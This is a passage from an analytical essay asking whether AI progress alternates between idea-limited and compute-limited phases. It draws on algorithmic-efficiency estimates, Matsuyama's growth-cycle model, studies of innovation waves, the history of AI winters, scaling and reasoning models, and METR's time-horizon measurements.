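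When the estimates are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, switching to an early transformer reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. That is 11.7 doublings of efficiency. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%.

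The total is unreliable, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude further. Changing the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The finding that the two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, because it holds at both ends of that range. Scale may matter even more than the paper suggests. The paper counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which this gain also grows with compute.

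### An idea's value depends on the compute available

The value of a scale-dependent innovation depends on how much compute a lab has. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels labs actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and almost all of it would have come from the transformer. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.

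The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The method doesn't change across the series, so the 63% comes entirely from growing compute.

### How much compute inventing an idea takes

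An idea that is useful only in a huge data center may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half could still have been developed if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

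The transformer would have survived easily, but the Chinchilla correction was much more expensive to find, because it required many large training runs.

These figures underestimate the compute used in the research, because Barnett counted only published experiments, which excludes failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The compute behind a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, and a compute limit that would have ruled out few past innovations would rule out many more.

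Researchers also have to recognize good ideas. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimportant in 2019 because people tested it on models too small to run short of memory. Developers later made it a standard part of several large models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many other methods look good only at small scale. Forethought argues that more compute makes it easier to spot ideas that depend on scale, because even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

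### DeepSeek-V3 and the chip shortage

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of progress under a chip shortage. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the model's final training run took 2.79 million GPU hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU hours on the faster H100. DeepSeek thus built a leading open model with about an eleventh of the GPU hours Meta used.

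DeepSeek trained its model in 2.79 million chip-hours by using mixture-of-experts, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. This is good evidence that ideas can make up for some missing chips. But Josephson notes that the most valuable of these methods work best at large scale. In his team's tests on a small model, three innovations that help at any scale together reduced the computing power needed by about 3.5-fold, while published estimates for the transformer at large scale are 10- to 50-fold. DeepSeek was short of chips by the standards of its American rivals, but it still used the equivalent of more than 300 chips running for a year.

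The comparison also leaves out DeepSeek's experiments. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for the model, DeepSeek developed five, and the other 12 came from researchers who were not necessarily short of chips. The case therefore shows that one company can use less computing power by drawing on the whole field's ideas, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the field would find ideas if everyone were short of chips.

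### Dividing the credit

Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so compute's share of the credit for AI progress depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The table shows this share as a fraction of the doublings in effective compute. The shares are only illustrative because the estimates cover different years and kinds of model.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Compute's share |
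|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 68% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 47% |
| Ho's 2026 guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 41% |

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute an even larger share. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold. Ideas mattered much more for models trained with less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

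But nearly all language models of those years were transformers, so this method attributed the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales to compute, while a comparison with LSTMs attributes it to ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme formula in which the credit given to ideas and compute depends on which improves first: capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, giving a capability of 100. Doubling both raises capability to 400, whatever the order. If compute doubles first, capability rises to 200 and then to 400 when the methods improve, so compute and ideas each seem to have contributed a doubling. If the methods improve first, capability stays at 100 until compute doubles, so compute seems to have contributed the whole increase.

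The alternation between ideas and compute is also uneven in this formula. When methods are ahead of compute, better methods add nothing and 1% more compute adds 2%. When methods are behind, a 1% improvement in either adds 1%. Compute can therefore be a lab's only constraint, whereas a lab that is short of ideas would still gain from more compute. Real innovations are less extreme, since some help at any scale. Still, this evidence is hard to reconcile with a strict age of ideas, in which more chips would add almost nothing.

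Past progress may still make ideas look more dependent on compute than they are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If it had stopped growing, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on existing chips.

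## Theories in which invention and construction take turns

The production function shows when researchers and compute can take turns limiting progress, but it doesn't explain why one would pull ahead or the other would later catch up. Economists have studied a similar problem for whole economies. In the model closest to the alternation claim, a growing stock of capital makes invention profitable, and a burst of invention then makes further invention unprofitable until capital catches up.

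### How Matsuyama's model works

Economists have two main explanations of long-run growth. In models that follow Robert Solow, economies grow by accumulating capital, such as machines and buildings. In models that follow Joseph Schumpeter and Paul Romer, economies grow because firms invent new products. *Growing Through Cycles* (Matsuyama, 1999) argued that the two explanations may describe different phases of the same economy's growth.

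In his model, firms make a final product from many intermediate goods, such as components. Anyone can invent a new intermediate good by spending a fixed amount of capital. For one period the inventor is the only seller and can charge more than the good costs to make. After that, anyone can make it, and competition pushes the price down to cost. People save a constant share of what the economy produces, and their savings become the next period's capital.

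When capital is scarce relative to the number of known goods, firms can make only a little of each. A new good would also sell in small quantities, so its inventor couldn't recover the fixed cost of inventing it. Nobody invents until enough capital has built up for a new good to sell well, and then many inventors enter the market in the same period.

Inventors enter together because their monopolies are short. Matsuyama took this part of the model from earlier work by Kenneth Judd, which *Globalization and Synchronization of Innovation Cycles* (Matsuyama, Sushko and Gardini, 2014) explains in detail. New goods compete fairly mildly with each other because their inventors all charge high prices, while last period's inventions are much tougher competition because they now sell at cost. An inventor who waits until everyone else has finished would therefore face tougher competition than one who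 enters with the others.

After a burst of invention, the monopolies on the new goods end and their prices fall. Buyers then want much more of them, and making them takes much more capital. Too little capital is left for another new good to be profitable, so invention stops until enough capital has accumulated.

Output and investment grow faster in the phase without invention. Aloi and Lasselle (2001), in *Growing Through Subsidies*, explain that manufacturing can then use the resources that had gone to invention. Capital is also scarce relative to the goods that need it, so each extra unit of capital adds more to output.

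### A worked example

The whole model reduces to one number, x, which is the amount of capital per known good. The units are chosen so that invention starts to pay when x rises above 1. In the notation of Gardini, Sushko and Naimzada (2008), in *Growing through chaotic intervals*, the next period's x follows from the current one:

- If x is below 1, next x = G·x^(1−1/σ).
- If x is above 1, next x = G·x/(1 + θ(x − 1)), where θ = (1 − 1/σ)^(1−σ).

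G is the factor by which capital grows in a period with invention, so a G of 1.1 means 10% growth. It is higher when people save more or the economy is more productive.

The symbol σ is a demand elasticity. If one intermediate good becomes 1% more expensive, its sales fall by about σ percent. A higher σ means that buyers switch between goods more readily, so inventors can't charge as much above cost. A separate parameter, s, measures how easily researchers and compute replace each other.

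Suppose σ is 5 and G is 1.1. An inventor then charges 25% more than the good costs to make. When the monopoly ends, the price falls by a fifth and sales roughly triple. An old good uses θ times as much capital as a new one, even counting the capital spent on inventing the new one, and θ here is 0.8^(−4), or about 2.44.

The table follows an economy that starts with 100 known goods. One unit of capital is the amount each old good needs before invention becomes profitable.

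| Period | Capital | Known goods | x | New goods | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.7 | 100 | 1.087 | 21.3 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 119.6 | 121.3 | 0.986 | 0 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 132.0 | 121.3 | 1.087 | 25.9 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 145.2 | 147.3 | 0.986 | 0 | 10.3% |

In period 1, the old goods use 100 units of capital and leave 8.7. Each new good needs 1/2.44 of a unit, so inventors introduce 21.3 of them. In period 2, all 121.3 goods are cheap, and invention would be profitable only with more than 121.3 units of capital. There are only 119.6, so nobody invents. From then on, x alternates between about 0.986 and 1.087.

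The economy could in principle avoid the cycle by keeping x at 1.041, with some invention in every period, but this balance is unstable. A small departure from it changes direction and grows by about 31% each period, until the economy alternates between invention and construction.

Growth is slightly faster with the cycle, as Matsuyama proved. In this example it averages 10.16% a period, compared with 10% at the unstable balance. The two phases have almost the same growth rate, 10.0% and 10.3%, even though the number of goods rises by 21% in one and not at all in the other. When σ is 5, the gap between the phases stays below one percentage point at any G once the economy has settled down, so the alternation would be hard to see from total output alone.

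### When the cycle is irregular or absent

The regular cycle appears only at some growth rates. Gardini and colleagues worked out what happens at every combination of G and σ, partly by proof and partly by numerical calculation. For σ = 5, their results are:

| G | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nobody invents, and growth stops |
| 1 to 1.0725 | Irregular swings |
| 1.0725 to 1.441 | Regular alternation, one period in each phase |
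| Above 1.441 | Some invention in every period |

The upper limit is θ − 1. When capital grows quickly, it catches up with the new goods within a single period, so invention never has to stop.

The only stable cycle has two steps, one with invention and one without. Gardini and colleagues showed that a stable four-step cycle, which an earlier economist had reported, can't exist. If the two-step cycle stops being stable, the result is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the exact path. When σ is 5, the chaos is mild because the economy passes through four narrow ranges of x in a fixed order. We can then predict which range comes next, but not the exact value of x.

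Matsuyama considered values of σ from 5 to 20 plausible. In examples with σ at 15, each pause in invention lasts one period, but the invention that follows can last one, two, three or sometimes more. The length of an invention phase can therefore be hard to predict, even though the model contains no random events.

The example with G at 1.1 is close to the chaotic range and settles slowly. A small disturbance shrinks by only about 5% with each full cycle, so it takes about 14 cycles to halve.

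The alternation doesn't depend on the simple way people save in the original model. Matsuyama (1999), in *Growing Through Cycles in an Infinitely-lived Agent Economy*, found it in an economy of people who live forever, provided that growth isn't too fast. Judd found similar phases in a version where time runs continuously and each monopoly lasts long enough, so dividing time into periods isn't the cause either.

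### How well the model fits AI

Nobody has fitted Matsuyama's model to AI. In a rough comparison, chips and data centers would be the capital, and new AI methods and products would be the goods. Sutskever's age of scaling would then be the phase in which capital builds up, and his new age of research would be the phase in which plentiful capital makes invention worthwhile again.

But ideas never run out in the model. Anyone who pays the fixed cost gets an invention, and invention stops only because it would lose money. Sutskever, by contrast, complains that labs with plenty of money don't know what to try.

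The timing is a more serious problem. A period in Matsuyama's model has no stated length in years, but it has to equal the time an inventor keeps a monopoly. If a monopoly lasts one year, Epoch AI's figure for the growth of chip capacity puts G at about 2.6. This is far above the upper limit of 1.44, so the model predicts no alternation. With σ at 5, alternation requires a monopoly shorter than about four and a half months. Because θ is always below 2.72, no value of σ allows alternation if a monopoly lasts longer than about seven months.

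A monopoly that short is possible. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, which would put G at about 1.38. But each phase would then last only about four months, while Sutskever's age of scaling lasted about five years. In the model, a five-year phase requires a five-year monopoly and capital that grows by less than about 11% a year. Spending on chips has grown much faster than that, though more slowly than chip capacity, because chips have become better value.

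A large outside shock could cause one long pause in invention. If such a shock cut x to 0.5 in the worked example, there would be no invention for five periods, and then the economy would return to short phases.

Inventors' monopolies are also different in AI. Google published the transformer, so rivals could use it at once, but labs now keep many methods secret. According to Matsuyama and colleagues, Judd showed that if inventors kept their monopolies forever, the cycle would disappear and the economy would move smoothly to a steady state.

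Matsuyama's model has a single kind of capital, used for both invention and production, much as AI labs use the same chips for research and for serving customers. But chips, power plants and buildings take different amounts of time to build, while in the model all savings become useful capital one period later. The model therefore can't produce the cycles that come from delayed supply. Invention in the model also uses only capital and no researchers, which is less strange for AI than for most industries now that labs use AI agents for some of their research.

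Much depends on whether new methods use up compute or save it. Reasoning models and coding agents gave labs new uses for their chips, much as a new good in the model takes capital from old ones. But algorithmic progress frees up capital, which would encourage more invention there.

An inventor in Matsuyama's model has to recover the cost of research from one period of sales, while AI labs spend investors' money on research that may take years to pay off. This funding works somewhat like a subsidy. Li and Zhang (2013) showed in *Subsidies in an Economy with Endogenous Cycles over Investment and Innovation Regimes* that a large enough subsidy for research, or for buying new goods, removes the cycle from the model. Aloi and Lasselle found that taxing inventors can create a cycle in an otherwise stable economy. Alternation might therefore become more likely if investors withdrew their money from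 AI research.

For the whole field to alternate between invention and construction, labs would also have to speed up and slow down together. Matsuyama and colleagues modeled two countries, each with its own innovation cycle. As trade became cheaper, inventors in both countries faced the same competitors, and the two cycles synchronized, with the smaller country adjusting to the larger one's timing. AI companies already sell in a largely shared market, so their cycles, if they have any, would probably synchronize too.

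### Cycles that depend on expectations

Other economists have explained alternating growth without assuming a shortage of capital. In *Growth Cycles* (Evans, Honkapohja and Romer, 1996), the economy switches between fast and slow growth because people's expectations change. Different kinds of capital are worth more together, so investment pays best when others are investing too. People therefore invest more when they expect fast growth and less when they expect slow growth, and in both cases their investment decisions produce the growth they expected.

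This resembles the AI industry in some ways. A data center is worth more if another company builds the power plant and a third writes software that customers will pay for. So a loss of confidence could slow construction even if researchers had plenty of good ideas and the technology hadn't changed.

Andrei Shleifer's 1986 model, which Matsuyama and colleagues compare with Judd's, adds a reason to hold back finished ideas. Firms receive new ideas at a steady rate, but each can profit from an idea for only one period before others copy it. If firms expect a boom, they wait for it to launch their ideas, and launching them all at once causes the boom. The timing of product launches would then be a misleading guide to when people had the ideas. However, AI labs have a reason not to wait, since a rival may release the same idea first.

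Shleifer's model also has an outcome in which everyone launches ideas immediately and no cycle occurs. Matsuyama's model has only one possible path from any starting point, so its cycle doesn't depend on what people believe.

### Competing designs and a dominant one

Industries can alternate between invention and construction even when the economy as a whole doesn't. In the 1970s, William Abernathy and James Utterback described how innovation changes as an industry matures. At first, firms try many designs and use flexible equipment, because the product may soon change. Early cars, for example, ran on steam, electricity or gasoline. Then one design wins most of the market. Firms stop changing the basic product, compete on cost and buy specialized machines that make it cheaply.

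In 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman turned this into a repeating cycle. A breakthrough starts a period of competing designs, which ends when a *dominant design* emerges. Firms then refine that design until the next breakthrough. In their histories of the cement, glass and minicomputer industries, sales peaked only after a dominant design appeared, but most technical progress came while designs were still competing.

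In their theory, the end of the search for a design makes it safe to invest heavily in capital, whereas in Matsuyama's model plentiful capital leads to invention. This is closer to Sutskever's account, in which companies invested once they had a reliable recipe. The transformer, which labs have spent years refining, also looks like a dominant design.

The comparison is weaker for equipment. A machine for stamping one car body is of little use for another, but a GPU can train many kinds of network. AI companies therefore have less reason to wait for a network design to settle before they buy chips, and a new design wouldn't necessarily make their old chips useless.

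Dominant designs are also much easier to identify afterwards. The current period would look like the end of a long phase of refinement if a new kind of network replaced the transformer next year, but like the middle of one if nothing replaced it for 20 years.

### Whether basic innovations come in waves

Some economists have looked for alternation on a much larger scale. In the 1920s, Nikolai Kondratieff argued that prices and output rise and fall in waves of about 50 years. In a 1939 book, Joseph Schumpeter attributed such waves to innovation. In his account, a radical innovation creates a new industry, imitators and improvers rush in, and growth slows once they have competed the profits away.

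Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, a review of the research, finds that Schumpeter never made the stronger claim that major innovations arrive in clusters about 50 years apart. Later writers often credit him with it. Schumpeter expected one radical innovation to attract related ones, which doesn't imply that unrelated innovations, such as a new drug and a new engine, should arrive together. He also denied that his theory implied cycles of a fixed length.

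In 1975, Gerhard Mensch argued that innovations, meaning inventions that firms have brought into use, cluster in depressions. He thought firms ignore radical inventions while their existing products make good profits, and turn to them in a depression because they have little left to lose. His evidence was that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. Matsuyama's model is similar in that people invent when they can gain less by making more of the existing goods. But growth in the invention phase of the worked example is only 0.3 percentage points slower, a much smaller slowdown than a depression.

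Other researchers disputed Mensch's data and his timing. Christopher Freeman and two colleagues pointed out that one of Mensch's main sources was never meant to be a representative list of innovations. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) reports that Freeman's group found weaker clustering, mostly at the start of an upswing. The group also thought that an innovation's date matters less than when it spreads, which may be many years later.

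### Testing for clusters

Random events also form clusters, just as tossing a coin produces runs of heads, so a test has to look for more clustering than chance would produce. The usual comparison is a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive independently of one another at some average rate. The variance of the number of innovations per decade, a measure of its spread, then equals the mean. If decades average 5 innovations, the variance should be about 5. Decades that alternated between 0 and 10 innovations would have the same mean but a variance of 25.

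Several early studies didn't make this comparison properly. Silverberg criticizes one for applying tests designed for normally distributed data to counts of rare events, which aren't normally distributed. The same study divided history into phases based on the dates of supposed long waves. Someone who picks the phases after seeing the data may be picking periods that were busy or quiet by chance.

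Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined earlier lists of basic innovations, the radical kind that can create new industries, counting each innovation once. They allowed for a long-term rise in the rate of innovation and tested several definitions of clustering. The counts varied more than they would under a Poisson process, so the innovations did cluster. But the clusters didn't recur at regular intervals, and a busy period didn't make further innovations more likely. These results supported only the weakest version of the clustering claim, that innovations bunch together at random.

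De Groot and Franses reached a different conclusion two years later. They fitted regular waves to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But their data cover the longest cycle only about three and a half times. If innovations bunch at random, a formula with five wavelengths will fit some of the bunches by chance. A good test would be whether the same five cycles predict innovations after 1976.

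Both studies depend on lists that experts compiled, and experts disagree about which innovations were basic and when they happened. A list for AI would have the same problem. The transformer could be dated to 2017 or to 2020, when labs began to scale it up. Changing a few such dates could create or remove a cluster.

Of the theories Silverberg reviews, a 2001 model by Li is closest to Sutskever's account. In Li's model, a scientific discovery opens a new field, engineers use up its best opportunities, and progress slows until another discovery. Ideas run short, which doesn't happen in Matsuyama's model. Li's model barely covers the supply of capital, so it explains only half of the alternation claim.

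Long swings in investment can arise without waves of invention. In a model by Silverberg and Lehnert, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, but firms can use each one only by buying new equipment. As firms replace their old equipment, the model economy produces irregular swings of roughly 40 to 60 years. In a related model by Reiner Franke, the length of the swings depends on how long the equipment lasts. AI chips wear out or become outdated much faster than railways, so if the same mechanism works in AI, its swings should be much shorter than 50 years.

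## Whether the history of AI shows alternating phases

If ideas and compute take turns limiting AI progress, compute should have grown fastest in different years from those in which the important methods arrived, and researchers in each phase should have complained about a shortage of whichever was the limit at the time. The decades before 2012 fit this pattern in places, but the years since mostly don't, because compute and methods have both advanced quickly throughout.

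### The AI winters

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. The first began in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funding council that AI had achieved little of what its researchers had promised. Britain stopped supporting most of its AI labs. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA cut its AI grants soon afterwards.

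Experts disagreed about what AI lacked. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program considers 10 options at each step, each further step it looks ahead multiplies the possibilities by ten, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only three steps further. On this view AI needed better methods, because a program that can examine a million possibilities could look about 20 steps ahead instead of six if it could discard all but two options at each step. But the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that computers were millions of times too weak, like an aircraft without enough horsepower.

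The idea of expert systems did more than faster machines to end this winter. These programs applied rules collected from human specialists, and they avoided the combinatorial explosion by sticking to one narrow subject. Digital Equipment Corporation used one from 1980 to check customers' computer orders, and other companies rushed to build their own. Many bought Lisp machines, which were designed to run the programming language Lisp and often cost $50,000 or more each.

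The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. By then, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well for much less money. Expert systems were also disappointing their owners, because every rule had to come from a person and large rule sets were hard to keep up to date. Edward Feigenbaum, who had pioneered these systems, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. DARPA cut its AI funding again, and Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, went bankrupt in 1993.

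Among early periods, 1973 to 1987 best fits the claim of alternating phases. A new idea attracted investment in hardware, then stopped producing progress while hardware kept getting cheaper. It is less clear that investment overshot, since Lisp machines failed largely because better computers replaced them, not because the world had built too much computing power.

### Neural networks and the wait for hardware

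Neural network researchers were short of compute at the same time as research on expert systems was running out of ideas. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet later used, but most of the field still took more than 20 years to accept deep networks.

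Hooker mainly blames hardware. An ordinary processor exchanges data with its memory through one narrow channel, which is too slow for training a network with many layers. Some researchers had pointed out by the early 1980s that neural networks need a chip that does many simple multiplications at once. Companies built a few highly parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but Hooker says most of them suited logic languages like Lisp better than neural networks. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after it lost its DARPA funding.

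In 1990, different limits held back different parts of AI, so a history that gives the whole field one limit at a time leaves out this difference. People who built expert systems had enough computing power but no good way to get knowledge into their programs. Neural network researchers could do that by letting the program learn from examples, but they lacked the hardware.

GPUs ended the hardware shortage. Chipmakers had developed them for video games, and researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Data had been scarce too, until 2009, when a research group released ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs. In 2012, AlexNet combined GPUs, ImageNet and a few new training techniques.

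This is the clearest case in AI of ideas being held back by a lack of compute. But the shortage ended because people who played video games paid for the chips, not because AI's investors saw it and built more capacity. The timing had nothing to do with how many good ideas AI researchers had. In Matsuyama's model, by contrast, capital builds up because invention has paused.

### Compute and methods from 2012 to 2024

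Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five an age of scaling. Training compute did not grow much faster after 2020 than before, which suggests that these names don't also describe what limited progress in each period. In 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used many more models and estimated a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold.

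The cost of that growth changed more. In 2013, a lab could increase its compute a hundredfold by moving from two GPUs to two hundred. By 2025, the same increase required building new data centers and finding power for them. That may be why the later years seem so different to people who lived through both periods.

Important methods also kept appearing. Attention, which lets a network link distant words directly, dates from 2014, and the residual connections that made very deep networks trainable date from 2015. Advances after 2020 included the Chinchilla correction to earlier scaling laws, step-by-step reasoning in prompts, and the training on human feedback that led to ChatGPT. Without an agreed list of important methods, nobody can say exactly when they peaked, but neither period had an obvious shortage.

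The transformer is hard to classify as an advance in either ideas or infrastructure, because it was an idea that ended a shortage of usable compute. GPUs were available, but the standard LSTM processed text one piece at a time and couldn't use them fully. Patel writes that by 2017, many researchers already saw attention as a way to spread training across more chips.

The scaling laws of 2020 fit Sutskever's account better. OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error fell along smooth curves as they added data, compute and network size, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Companies could already buy the chips, but until this finding they lacked a good reason to spend so much on one model. OpenAI published GPT-3 about four months later.

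Expert testimony from the scaling years is mixed. Sutskever's earlier interview with Patel, given while he was at OpenAI, has a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated", which is the view one would expect in that phase if the alternation claim were true. But a chapter title is weak evidence, and others were already stressing ideas. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs it wrote correctly from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion dollars would raise it only to 90%. Users had already beaten those figures by finding cleverer ways to use existing models. CSET also saw signs that the growth of training compute was slowing, but this was wrong or at least premature.

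### Two classic accounts that don't involve turns

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that use a lot of computation work best in the long run. He wrote that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a method based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one by using far more compute. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

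Sutton describes an apparent cycle driven by AI researchers' choice of methods, not by scarce compute. He thinks compute gets cheaper every year, whatever researchers do, but that they mistakenly choose methods as if the supply were fixed. The new phase begins when they stop doing so.

Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" give ideas a larger role than his conclusion does. Go programs reached the same point about 20 years after chess programs, and Sutton says that learning from self-play was important in Go, though it did little for the 1997 chess program. Someone who believes in alternating phases could count self-play learning as the idea Go had been missing. The lesson also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper. If problems with power or construction limited the supply of compute for ten years, researchers who used human knowledge to save compute might have the better strategy.

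Hooker objects to the idea of alternating phases because compute isn't one quantity. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it happens to suit the chips and software of its day. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, so few researchers had the resources to test how good they were at scale.

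Chip economics can delay such an idea. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and had to stay in use for more than three years to pay off. Designers therefore optimized for methods that already worked. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, since chips built for them may hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The field could therefore seem short of ideas because it lacks chips that run the existing ones well.

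Ideas also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can develop methods for chips that aren't yet common and so create a market for those chips. If chips and ideas shape each other, they can't easily have separate phases. But Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different hardware, which makes her theory difficult to test.

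### Reasoning models since 2024

By 2024, labs were worried about running out of good new text for pre-training, and reasoning models gave them another way to turn compute into performance.

Progress then sped up on most measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

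The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Labs haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

A new method evidently mattered here. But over the same few months, labs also gave models more compute when answering and used more reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. The method was itself a way to use more compute, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the progress.

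### What METR's time horizons can show

The best-known measure of recent progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

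METR's original chart showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated it in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit were also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

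The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024. The fast growth since then is therefore more impressive, and the chart is a poor guide to when progress sped up.

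Horizons for real work are also much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from staff giving AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.

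None of these results can show whether ideas or compute caused the gains. A horizon would rise in the same way whether labs found a better training method or ran the old one on far more chips, and labs have been doing both.

### Attempts to separate the causes at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR tried to separate the causes of faster AI progress by studying Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

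Even if training compute doesn't explain an acceleration, compute for experiments still might. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is compute for research. If progress doubled while C stayed the same, L must have grown about 3.5-fold. If L and C grew by the same factor, each only had to double, and 45% of the credit goes to compute.

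Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The argument is plausible, but the incentive doesn't establish how many chips Anthropic bought. His formula also can't reveal alternating phases, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 1. This means 1% more labor always adds 0.55% to progress, however scarce compute becomes.

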